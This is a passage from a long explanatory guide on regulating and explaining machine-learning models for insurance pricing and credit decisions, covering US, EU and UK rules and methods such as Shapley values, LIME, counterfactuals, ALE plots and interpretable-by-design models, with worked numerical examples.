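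New York's Department of Financial Services set out its expectations in a July 2024 circular letter on pricing and underwriting. An insurer checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If the model does, the insurer decides whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. Even if there is, the insurer must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. The Department expects insurers to run these tests before a model goes live, at regular intervals afterwards and whenever they make a material change to it.

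The search for alternatives is the most demanding step. Suppose an insurer can explain an 8% premium gap between two groups by differences in claims costs between postcodes. If replacing postcodes with larger areas cuts the gap to 3% and barely affects accuracy, the original model is hard to defend, even though every factor in it predicts claims.

New York also expects insurers to give specific reasons when they refuse cover or charge more, and does not accept a vendor's trade secrets as an excuse for vague reasons. In practice, an insurer should not buy a pricing model for use in New York unless the vendor will supply reasons for individual prices.

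### The IAIS paper, the EIOPA opinion and the UK

The IAIS paper of July 2025 describes what supervisors can do when an insurer can't adequately explain a complex model. They can have the insurer restrict the model's use, run it only as a challenger to a simpler model, or pair it with explanation tools. The paper explains how to apply existing international standards and creates no new ones, so an insurer's obligations still come from national law.

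Using the complex model as a challenger is often the most attractive of these options for motor insurance. If boosted trees reveal a costly combination that the insurer's GLM misses, such as young drivers in powerful cars, an actuary can check it against the claims data and add a term for it. The insurer benefits from the complex model but charges only prices it can explain. This works less well if the trees gain their accuracy from hundreds of small combinations, because adding them all would make the GLM unreadable too.

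In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors in the EU on insurers' use of AI. The opinion covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including most systems that price motor and home insurance. It explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems and creates no new obligations.

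EIOPA wants insurers to assess the risk of each use of machine learning and scale their controls to it. Insurers should be able to explain a system's results meaningfully, in simple, non-technical language for customers and, where needed, with detailed information about the whole model for supervisors and auditors. If an insurer can't fully explain a model, it can compensate with other controls, such as more human oversight. A European motor insurer can therefore use boosted trees, but it should record why its other controls are strong enough.

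The UK has no equivalent of SS1/23 for insurers, whereas Canada's E-23 will cover insurers from May 2027. UK insurers that use internal models to calculate their capital must validate those models, but this requirement does not cover premium models. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, looks mainly at the resulting prices. It requires insurers to show that their products offer fair value and, since January 2022, to offer renewing home and motor customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would pay. An insurer that used a model to identify loyal customers and charge them more than equivalent new customers would break this rule, even if it could fully explain the model.

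### Life insurance, health insurance and credit under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance for individuals. It also classes AI as high-risk when it is used to assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them credit scores, except to detect fraud. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the start date of the high-risk requirements for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

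A firm that builds such a system must manage its risks, check the quality and representativeness of the data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also make the system transparent enough for users to interpret the output. The Act does not ban black-box models or require a particular explanation method. For pricing and credit, the firm can assess its own compliance and then registers the system in an EU database.

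An insurer or bank that uses a high-risk system has further duties, even if it bought the system. Before first using it for these purposes, the firm must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The firm must also tell customers that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Customers significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

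A firm that uses a system before the start date does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the system's design. This exemption may not last long for pricing models, which insurers often rebuild as new claims arrive.

The Act's definition of AI also leaves some doubt about whether it covers simple models. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines suggest that some uses of linear and logistic regression fall outside the definition, but the wording is unclear. A life insurer that prices with a generalized linear model should get legal advice before assuming the model is exempt.

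### The decision to lend and the rate charged

US borrowers get a better explanation of a lender's decision about whether to lend than of the rate it charges.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to send an adverse-action notice when it refuses an application. The notice must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. "Your score was too low" is not specific enough. A lender that uses a boosted-tree model to predict default has to turn the model's output into reasons such as high card balances or a short credit history. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

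When a lender offers a loan at a higher rate than the applicant requested, Regulation B treats the offer as a counteroffer. The lender has to send an adverse-action notice only if the applicant turns it down. For example, an applicant who asks for $20,000 over five years at 7% and accepts the bank's offer of 11% would pay about $2,330 more in interest, but the bank wouldn't have to send the notice.

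A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a bank to send a risk-based pricing notice to a borrower who accepts its offer if the bank used a credit report and gave the borrower materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its other customers get. A bank with five price tiers can comply by sending the notice to everyone outside the best two. Alternatively, it can give all applicants their credit scores with some general information instead of sending individual notices.

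When the bank used a credit score, the notice gives the borrower that score and the main factors that lowered it, but it does not have to explain the bank's own pricing model. If a neural network added two percentage points because of the borrower's job history, the borrower might never find out. This is a serious gap in the US rules, since many people would be more likely to dispute a $2,330 charge if they knew the reason.

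Both notices were still mandatory in early December 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's recent revision of Regulation B dealt mainly with whether lenders are liable for policies that unintentionally harm a protected group, and it left the notice requirements in place. Regulation B has no exemption for models too complex to explain. The Bureau also withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should rely on the regulations and not on older circulars about algorithms.

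EU borrowers have stronger rights to an explanation. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. A lender must tell customers when it has used automated processing of their data to personalise an offer. If the lender assessed their creditworthiness automatically, customers can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

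In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled on what counts as an explanation under data protection law, in a case about an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. It held that providing a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that a company could say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is possible even with a black-box model.

The AI Act's credit category covers a model that predicts default to help set a loan rate, because that model assesses creditworthiness. It probably doesn't cover a separate model that estimates the highest rate the borrower will accept, although that model also affects the price.

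### One motor premium explained to three people

Suppose a US insurer uses boosted trees to set motor premiums in a state that allows credit-based scores. It quotes one driver $1,420 a year, of which $994 (70%) is for expected claims. The average premium is $1,100. The insurer uses Shapley values to divide the $320 difference among the model's inputs, as in this invented example:

| Input | Effect on the premium |
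|---|---|
| At-fault accident 18 months ago | +$210 |
| ZIP code | +$90 |
| Credit-based score | +$70 |
| Electric car, a new model | +$60 |
| Low annual mileage | −$80 |
| All other inputs | −$30 |
| **Total** | **+$320** |

**The supervisor** needs to know whether the insurer treats all drivers lawfully, so this table is only a starting point. In the filing, drivers with one recent accident pay 28% more than drivers without one, and their past claims were 32% higher, which supports the surcharge. The insurer also includes this driver among its sample records, so the state's actuary can run the documented rules and get $1,420. For the ZIP code, the actuary would want claims data by area. In New York, the insurer must also have tested whether its prices disadvantage any protected group.

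**The internal validator** checks whether the model is right by looking for parts of the price that the data do not support. The validator retrains the model ten times on different samples. The premium stays between $1,360 and $1,480, but the effect of the electric car ranges from −$40 to +$170. The data contain only 200 of these cars, so the $60 effect is mostly noise. The validator recommends treating the car like similar models until more claims arrive.

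A GLM prices the same policy at $1,310, which is $110 less than the boosted trees. The validator traces most of the gap to the extra amount the boosted trees add for an accident in this ZIP code compared with elsewhere. The GLM has no term for that combination. To test the models, the validator compares predictions with claims for 4,000 drivers in similar areas who had accidents and were not in the training data. The boosted trees predicted an average of $930 per driver, and the actual average was $950. If individual claims costs have a standard deviation of $4,000, the average has a standard error of about $63, so the $20 difference could easily be chance. If the GLM predicted $860, its $90 error could be chance too, so the test would slightly favour the boosted trees but not settle the question.

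The customer needs to know what raised the price and what to do if the information is wrong. The insurer can run the model again without the accident, which gives a price of $1,180, or $240 less. That is the amount the customer would save without the accident, so it is more useful to them than "Your accident contributed $210 relative to the average", which is accurate but not very helpful. The two figures differ partly because the accident also increases the ZIP code's effect on the price. Shapley values split that joint effect between the two inputs, while the second run removes all of it.

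Using a credit-based score also makes the insurer subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires it to tell customers when a credit report leads to a higher premium, even on a first policy. In 2007 the US Supreme Court decided that "higher" means higher than the price the insurer would have charged without the report. The insurer therefore runs the model with a neutral score and gets $1,355. The actual premium is $65 higher, so the insurer must send the notice, name the credit bureau and explain how to get a free report and dispute errors.

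An insurer could tell the customer, "Your premium is $1,420. The main reason is the June 2025 accident on your record. Without it, you would pay $1,180. Your credit information also raised your premium. If either record is wrong, please tell us." If the accident was another driver's, the insurer can correct the record, rerun the model and lower the premium by $240.

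## Methods for explaining a black-box price, and how far to trust them

The insurer in the last example explained one premium with Shapley values and a second run of the model. Both are post hoc methods, which explain a finished model. Most post hoc methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a firm can also use them on a vendor's model if the vendor lets it run enough cases.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one output and matter most to customers, from global explanations, which describe the whole model and matter more to developers, validators and regulators. The main methods address different questions:

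| Method | Question | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How far did each input move this price from a reference price? | Validators, trading desks, staff who explain prices |
| Local linear approximation (LIME) | Which inputs matter for small changes around this case? | Developers and validators |
| Counterfactual | What would have to be different for the price to change? | Customers |
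| Partial dependence and accumulated local effects | How does the average price change as one input rises? | Validators and supervisors |
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this input? | Developers and validators |

### Dividing an option's gain with Shapley values

Suppose a bank holds a one-year call option with a strike of $100 and values it with the Black–Scholes formula, with interest rates at zero. The share price (the "spot") rises from $100 to $110 and volatility from 20% to 30%, which raises the option's value from $7.966 to $18.141. The bank wants to know how much of the $10.175 gain came from each input.

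If only the spot had moved, the option would be worth $14.292. If only volatility had moved, it would be worth $11.924. The effect of each input therefore depends on which one the bank changes first:

| Order of changes | Effect of spot | Effect of volatility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot first | $6.326 | $3.849 | $10.175 |
| Volatility first | $6.217 | $3.958 | $10.175 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$6.272** | **$3.903** | **$10.175** |

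The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so about $6.27 of the gain goes to the spot and $3.90 to volatility. With n inputs, the value for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In this example, v(S) is the option's value when the inputs in S have moved and the others have not. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is a half.

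For a motor premium, which has no previous day to compare with, the usual software replaces the inputs outside S with values from other customers and averages the resulting premiums. This is why the earlier table started from the average premium. The explanation depends on which customers are used for comparison. If the insurer compares a 20-year-old only with other drivers under 25, age will explain very little of the premium.

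Shapley values always add up to the total, so this isn't evidence that the explanation is good. A trading desk would normally multiply each input's move by the option's sensitivity to it at the start of the day, which gives $5.40 for the spot and $3.97 for volatility and leaves $0.81 unexplained. Shapley values divide that remainder among the inputs. The desk may learn more by reporting it separately, because a large remainder shows that the sensitivities changed a lot during the move.

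Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because the number of sets doubles with every added input. Twenty inputs have about a million sets, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. For trees, TreeSHAP avoids this by using the tree structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives its computing time as proportional to the number of trees, times the end points per tree, times the square of the depth. For the 500-tree model described earlier, with a depth of three, that product is only 36,000. For neural networks, firms usually take a random sample of sets, so the explanation has sampling error.

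In the international insurance supervisors' example of a customer explanation, driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. A percentage like this is ambiguous. In the earlier example, the accident added $210, which is 66% of the $320 difference from the average but 39% of the total of all increases and decreases, ignoring their signs. Giving the amount in dollars, with the reference premium beside it, avoids the problem.

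### Explaining one price with LIME or a counterfactual

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The software makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs the black-box model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it chooses the numbers a and b₁ to bₙ that minimise:

Σ wₖ × [ f(zₖ) − (a + b₁zₖ₁ + … + bₙzₖₙ) ]²

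Here f is the black-box model, zₖ is an altered copy and wₖ is its weight. The slopes b₁ to bₙ are the explanation.

LIME's result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. When the spot is $80 and volatility is 20%, the option above gains about $0.155 for each $1 rise in the share price. A straight line between the option's values at $60 and $100 rises by $0.20 per dollar. A trader who hedged with the steeper slope would hold 28% too many shares. A validator who uses LIME should therefore record the width of the neighbourhood and try other widths.

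LIME and Shapley values often rank inputs differently. In a test on credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs. The rank correlation among those eight was only 0.52, and LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh by Shapley value. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that the methods explain different things, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. But a lender that has to list the main reasons for refusing a loan must choose one method, and it should choose before seeing which list looks better.

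A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would produce a different result. The software searches for the case x′ that is closest to the real case x and whose model output f(x′) meets a target, such as a premium below $1,200 or a default risk below 3%. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have been offered one on £45,000.

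Most customers can understand such a statement, but the software that produces it has to change linked inputs together. If this applicant has £15,000 of debt, the higher income would also cut the ratio of debt to income from 50% to 33%. A program that raises income but leaves the ratio at 50% is testing an impossible combination, and it will probably overstate the income needed. The statement also holds only for the current model. A retrained model may refuse the same customer at £45,000, so the lender should not present the figure as a promise.

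### Plots and importance scores for the whole model

A partial dependence plot shows how the average price changes with one input. To find the point for age 20, the insurer takes all N drivers in its data, sets every driver's age to 20, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's prices:

PD(20) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ f(age 20, other details of driver i)

It then repeats this for age 21 and so on. US state regulators accept this plot, among others, in a rate filing for a boosted-tree model.

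The calculation includes drivers who have held a licence for 40 years but whose age has been set to 20. The training data contained no such drivers, so the model's price for them may be almost arbitrary. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey of methods for insurers, gives a similar example of people who are 1.80 metres tall and weigh 10 kg.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid this. The insurer would proceed as follows:

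1. Divide the drivers into narrow age bands, such as 20 to 21.
2. Run the model twice for each driver in a band, once at each end of the band, and average the differences in price.
3. Add up these averages from the youngest band to the oldest, then shift the whole curve so that its average is zero.

As a formula, with Nₖ drivers in band k and band edges aₖ₋₁ and aₖ:

ALE(age) = Σ (1 ÷ Nₖ) × Σ [ f(aₖ, other details of driver i) − f(aₖ₋₁, other details of driver i) ] − constant

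The outer sum covers the bands up to the chosen age, and the inner sum covers the drivers in each band. No driver's age changes by more than the width of a band, so the combinations stay realistic. ALE also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence. With 100,000 drivers and 50 ages, it takes 200,000 runs instead of 5 million.

Both plots show averages, which can hide opposite effects. If a more powerful car adds £120 to half of the premiums and takes £120 off the other half, the plot is flat. A validator can check for this by drawing separate lines for individual drivers.

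Permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs when someone shuffles one input:

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

Suppose a lender's house-price model has a typical error of 8%. If the lender shuffles the location values among the houses and the error rises to 13%, location has a permutation importance of five percentage points. The calculation needs known outcomes, such as sale prices, and it doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the price.

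Shuffling also creates impossible cases, such as a studio flat with five bathrooms. A firm can avoid this by shuffling only among similar cases, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that such conditional methods can greatly understate the importance of correlated inputs. In a linear model with two inputs whose correlation is 0.95, only about 10% of each input's variance (1 − 0.95²) remains once the other is known, so the conditional score falls to about 10% of what it would be for independent inputs, even though the model's coefficients are the same. Zhu and Apley propose a score based on ALE that avoids both problems and takes far less computing, and it performed better in their own tests.

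### Identical prices with different explanations

Suppose every driver in an insurer's data passed the driving test at 17, so that age and years with a licence always differ by 17. The insurer could fit either of these models:

- Model A: premium = £900 − £10 × (age − 17)
- Model B: premium = £900 − £10 × years with a licence

For each driver in the data, Model A and Model B give the same premium. The average driver is 47 and pays £600, while a 37-year-old pays £700. The usual Shapley values attribute the extra £100 entirely to age under Model A and entirely to driving experience under Model B. No test on these data can show which model is better, so the explanation given to the customer depends on an arbitrary choice by the developer or the software.

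Each explanation is correct for its own model, but the models can quote the same person different prices. For a 37-year-old who passed the test at 30, Model A gives £700 and Model B gives £830.

The conditional version of the Shapley value removes the disagreement. It fills in missing inputs using only customers who match on the known inputs, while the usual, marginal version uses all customers. Knowing either the driver's age or years with a licence is then enough to predict £700, so each input gets £50 under both models. But this gives £50 to an input that the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

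Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose. The marginal version was better for finding changes that would alter a model's prediction. In a study of gene data with a model that used few inputs, the conditional version found more of the true factors. A customer who wants to know how to get a lower price needs the marginal version.

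Real inputs rarely move together perfectly, but imperfect correlation can cause the same problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can always have three properties at once: it matches the model, it stays the same after retraining, and it places every input above or below every other. This is because, if two equally good models rank salary and bonus in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of the two must be wrong for one of the models. Proof-checking software confirmed the result.

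Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income and three unrelated inputs. They trained 25 boosted-tree models that differed only in their random starting point. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on the model. A lender could therefore describe its own model accurately in every refusal notice and still give some applicants a reason that depended on chance.

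Rankings flip on retraining when inputs are both correlated and similarly important. Correlation alone isn't enough. On real data from the lending platform Lending Club, the same researchers found no unstable pairs, even though age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age mattered about three times as much as credit history, so retraining never reversed their order.

Averaging the Shapley values over 25 models made every applicant's main reason stable in the simulation, with income measures tied in 12.3% of cases. Averaging works less well for nearly duplicate inputs. In Taiwanese credit card data, two consecutive monthly bills still swapped places 16% of the time after averaging. The average also describes 25 models, while the lender probably uses one. The averaged reason may therefore not be the reason for the refusal, unless the lender bases its decisions on the models'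 average prediction.

### The Bank of England staff experiment

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's staff, published *Explainability in machine learning*, which tests how well four of these methods identify the most important inputs. The test uses two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs are independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. In both, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so the true importance of every input is known.

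They fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network to each dataset. They applied Shapley values, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each model, and compared the resulting rankings with the true ranking. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

With independent inputs, every method recovered the ranking almost perfectly. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. For a list of ten inputs, a correlation of 0.8 means a typical input is about two places from its true position, and 0.3 means more than three places. Some of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten and were replaced by inputs with little or no importance.

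The correlations in the data were mostly weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes the methods unreliable. However, a minority of their inputs had stronger correlations, and the published results do not separate the effects of strong and weak correlations. A firm therefore shouldn't treat 0.20 as a threshold.

The PRA used this research in its October 2025 slides for banks, before it was published. The slides' key message was that using such techniques on an AI model "is likely to mislead" about which inputs matter, and therefore about how the model behaves. The slides name Shapley values, LIME and partial dependence plots. The views in the post are not necessarily the Bank's, but a bank supervised by the PRA should expect questions if its validation report relies on a Shapley ranking of correlated inputs.

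An older working paper from the Spanish central bank, *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (Alonso and Carbó, 2022), was more encouraging. It also used artificial data with known drivers, and it tested Shapley values and permutation importance on boosted trees and a neural network that predicted loan defaults. Shapley values identified the important inputs more accurately, particularly for boosted trees, although the results varied a lot with the data and the model. The inputs had little correlation, and Alonso and Carbó warned that performance would change if the correlation were higher. The two studies are therefore compatible, with the Spanish one being better evidence about which method to prefer when inputs are nearly independent and the Bank of England one about what happens when inputs are correlated.

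### Finding the true drivers is different from describing the model

Cickovic and Serafino compared each explanation with the formula that generated the data. An explanation method has access only to the fitted model, which may differ from that formula.

Suppose claims depend only on annual mileage, but mileage is correlated with the length of a driver's commute. A boosted-tree model may use commute length for some splits because it carries much of the same information. A nonzero Shapley value for commute length would then accurately reflect the model but not what causes claims, so it would count as an error in the experiment.

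An example in the PRA slides suggests that this explains part of the result. It lists the top ten inputs for all sixteen combinations of model and method. For the linear regression, all four methods put the two most important inputs in the top two places. The large mistakes came with the more flexible models. In three of the sixteen lists, an input that truly ranked 35th or 36th out of 50 came second. The regression had the same form as the formula used to generate the data, so it could recover the true weights, while the trees and networks could spread an input's effect over others correlated with it.

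The experiment therefore shows only that a bank should not read a Shapley ranking as a list of what causes defaults or claims, which is a narrower warning than the PRA gave. It doesn't show that the ranking misdescribes the model, because nobody compared the rankings with what the fitted models used. The marginal methods can still misdescribe a model, since they run it on unrealistic cases, but measuring how often this happens would require a different test.

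The distinction matters less to a validator than it might seem. A model that relies on commutes instead of mileage will misprice customers if more of them start working from home. An accurate description of the model would show that it relies on commutes, but the validator would need to know enough about driving to see the danger.

### Grouped inputs, conditional values and what-if tests

The simplest remedy is to explain correlated inputs as a group. In the example with age and driving experience, the two inputs together get £100 under both models, so the explanation no longer depends on the developer's arbitrary choice. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping, as do Alonso and Carbó.

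Defining the groups can take a lot of research when a model has hundreds of overlapping inputs. Grouping also hides detail that some readers need. If an insurer puts postcode and credit score in a group called "financial circumstances", a supervisor can't see how much postcode adds, and a customer can't tell which record to check. The insurer should keep the individual figures for supervisors and customers, and report how much those figures change when it retrains the model.

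Conditional Shapley values avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs, but the firm has to estimate how all the inputs vary together, which is slow and unreliable when there are many. They can also assign importance to an input the model doesn't use, so a lender could tell an applicant that a refusal was partly due to something that had no effect on it. Another version of Shapley values uses a diagram of which inputs cause which others, but few firms have one they could defend.

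Structured what-if tests seem the most useful remedy for pricing. The firm chooses realistic changes, moves linked inputs together and records what happens to the price. For the call option, suppose the share falls from $100 to $80 and volatility rises from 20% to 30%, a common combination in a market fall. The option loses $4.43. If the bank tests the two moves separately, it gets a loss of $6.78 from the share price and a gain of $3.96 from volatility, which add up to a net loss of only $2.82.

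What-if tests describe the model's behaviour directly, so they don't depend on any rule for dividing credit among the inputs. But 50 inputs at three levels each give more than 10²³ combinations, so people have to choose which scenarios to test, and the model may behave badly in one that nobody chose. Cickovic and Serafino recommend what-if tests but did not include them in their experiment, so there is no comparable figure for how well they work. A later section covers more specific tests for derivatives.

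### Testing an explanation

A firm can test an explanation as it would test a model, by using it to predict something and checking the result. In the option example, the Shapley value of the spot was $6.27. If the bank moves the spot back to $100 and leaves volatility at 30%, the option's value falls by $6.22, so the explanation is off by $0.05. By the same test, the Shapley value of the accident in the motor premium example is off by $30.

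Sarpong and Commey describe several broader tests. A validator can replace the model's learned weights with random ones and confirm that the explanation changes, since one that stays the same cannot be describing the model. The validator can also remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and check whether accuracy falls more than it does when random inputs are removed. Retraining takes a lot of computing, and correlated inputs complicate the test because the retrained model can recover much of the lost information from the remaining inputs.

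A firm can also adapt the central banks' approach to test fidelity. It takes its real customer data, with the correlations intact, writes a formula that uses a few known inputs, and runs the explanation tool on that formula as if it were the black box. Because no model has been trained, any credit given to an input outside the formula is the tool's error. The test takes little effort, and a validator could reasonably ask for it before accepting any vendor's explanation package.

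*Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* (Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon, 2026) used retraining to check an explanation of a derivatives model. To price with a model in which volatility moves at random, a bank must first calibrate it, which means finding the parameters that reproduce market option prices. A neural network can do this almost instantly from a grid of volatilities, one for each combination of strike and expiry. But the network might rely on parts of the grid where the market has few reliable quotes.

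The paper uses two kinds of Shapley value. The usual kind measures how much the network's output moves when an input changes. It fills in missing volatilities from other grids, which may create a grid that no market could produce. The second kind, νSHAP, measures whether a set of inputs is enough to keep the output roughly the same, and checks this only against complete grids from the dataset. Both gave most weight to options with short expiries and to strikes far from the current share price, which broadly fits the theory of these models. The usual values were concentrated in small regions, while the νSHAP values were spread over wider ones, which suggests that neighbouring quotes carry much of the same information.

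That finding implied that most of the network's inputs were unnecessary. Afzali and colleagues removed about two-thirds of a 54-point grid and retrained the network. Its average error in the parameters fell from 0.00046 to 0.00039, though this small improvement may be due to chance in training. A bank could test in the same way whether a network can work without quotes that are often missing.

The grids in this study came from simulations, so they had no missing quotes or market noise. The inputs were also transformed before training, so each one mixes several points on the grid. The study's maps therefore show broad regions, and a bank cannot use them to measure how much the network relies on any single option.

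A firm can also use an explanation to design a simpler model and then test that model instead. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, trained a neural network to predict share-price moves and trading volumes, and used Shapley values to find the shapes of the main relationships. They wrote those shapes into a short formula, which predicted about as well as the network and better than a standard linear model. An error in the Shapley values would have done limited harm, because the formula would have predicted poorly.

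## Choosing and testing a machine-learning premium model

An insurer can avoid many of the problems with explanation methods by choosing a premium model that people can read directly. It can measure how much accuracy it loses by doing so. It also has to test whatever model it chooses, because a readable model can still be wrong.

### From claim frequency and severity to a premium

Insurers usually split the expected cost of a policy into two parts. Frequency is the expected number of claims per year of cover, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026), in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*, give the standard formula:

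expected cost per year = expected frequency × expected severity

The insurer fits a separate model to each part, multiplies the two predictions, and adds expenses and profit. Suppose a 22-year-old in a city wants to insure a powerful car. With invented numbers, four kinds of model might work out the expected cost like this:

| Model | Frequency | Severity | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.06 × 1.5 (under 25) × 1.2 (city) = 0.108 | £3,000 × 1.1 (powerful car) = £3,300 | £356 |
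| Additive model with pairs | 0.06 × 1.6 (age 22) × 1.2 (city) × 1.15 (young driver, powerful car) = 0.132 | £3,300 | £437 |
| Neural network built around the GLM | 0.108 × 1.16 (network's correction) = 0.125 | £3,300 | £413 |
| Boosted trees | 500 tree outputs add up to −2.00, and e^(−2.00) = 0.135 | 500 tree outputs add up to 8.12, and e^(8.12) = £3,361 | £455 |

An actuary can challenge every number in the first two rows. The third row shows that the network raised the GLM's frequency by 16%, but not why. The boosted trees give only the totals.

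Severity models have much less data than frequency models because they can be fitted only to policies with claims. One dataset that Deprez and colleagues used covers about 678,000 French motor policies, of which 24,944 could be used for severity. An insurer might therefore reasonably choose a complex model for frequency and a simple one for severity. It should also test the two predictions multiplied together, because if both are 10% too low, the premium is 19% too low.

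Policies also last for different lengths of time, so a simple average of customers' claim frequencies can be misleading. Suppose one customer is insured for a full year without a claim, and another has an accident after five weeks, writes off the car and cancels. The second customer had one claim in about 0.1 years, or ten a year, so the simple average is five claims a year. The right figure is one claim divided by 1.1 years of cover, or 0.91. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) recommends weighting by time insured in both fitting and testing, partly because accidents often end policies early.

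### Models that are interpretable by design

A generalised additive model (GAM) has one curve for each rating factor, and the insurer can add a heat map for any two factors that matter in combination.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from boosted trees. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, describe how it works:

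1. The software sorts each input into bins, such as narrow age bands.
2. It fits a small tree to the model's current errors using only one input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction.
3. It does the same for the next input, and goes round all the inputs many times.
4. It then looks for the most useful pairs of inputs and fits those in the same way.

Each tree in steps 2 and 3 uses one input, so the software can add up all the trees for age to get a single table of age effects. Doing this for every input reduces thousands of trees to one table per input. If the model has no pairs, the usual Shapley values match these tables exactly (on the log scale), so no separate explanation needs checking. If it has pairs, there is more than one way to divide an effect between the age curve and a heat map that includes age, so the "effect of age" can change even when no premium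 does.

Neural networks can have a similar structure. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) proposes a network (PIN) that calculates one number for each input and each pair of inputs, then takes their weighted sum. Nine inputs give nine single effects and 36 pair effects. Another design, LocalGLMnet, uses a network to choose a set of GLM coefficients for each customer. A person can read each customer's coefficients but not the rule the network used to choose them.

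It is debatable whether a model with 36 heat maps is readable. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, define an interpretable pricing model as one that meets requirements specific to the field, chosen so that people can easily understand cause and effect within the model. Nobody has to understand every weight. Their requirements include showing the exact effect of each factor and each interaction, and leaving out factors that hardly matter. They fit the model by minimising:

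average prediction error + ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + …

Each P measures how badly the model breaks one requirement, such as smoothness, and each ω is a weight that the insurer chooses. A larger ω gives a smoother or smaller model, but usually a somewhat less accurate one.

### Monotonic constraints and limits on interactions

A monotonic constraint forces a prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. An insurer might require that expected claims never fall as annual mileage increases. Boosted-tree software can enforce this during training by rejecting any split that breaks the rule. EBM software can also correct a curve after training. If the multipliers for four mileage bands are 1.10, 1.30, 1.22 and 1.40, with equal numbers of drivers in each band, the software replaces the middle two with their average, 1.26.

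These constraints remove many of the odd results that a customer or regulator would question, but each one needs a good reason. Krúpová and colleagues found that predicted severity fell with age among young drivers, levelled off in middle age and rose again among older drivers. A constraint on age would have mispriced either young or older drivers.

Constraints also do little to make a large model readable, but limiting interactions helps. If each tree splits only once, boosting produces one curve per input. If the trees have two levels of splits, no path through a tree combines more than two inputs, so the insurer can rewrite the whole model as curves and heat maps. With three levels, the model can contain three-way effects that no flat chart can show. In the frequency test by Krúpová and colleagues, the best settings for XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, had only two levels,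 so the supposed black box contained no interactions among more than two inputs.

The insurer should also limit the number of pairs, since 12 rating factors can form 66 pairs. EBM software lets the user set a maximum or list the permitted pairs.

### Published comparisons with the GLM

Most studies measure frequency errors with the Poisson deviance. For one policy with a year of cover, it is:

2 × [predicted − actual + actual × ln(actual ÷ predicted)]

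The last term is zero if there are no claims. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicts 0.1 claims for a driver scores 0.2 if the driver has none and about 2.8 if the driver has one. Most of the deviance comes from chance, because no model can predict which careful drivers will crash this year, so even large improvements look small in percentage terms.

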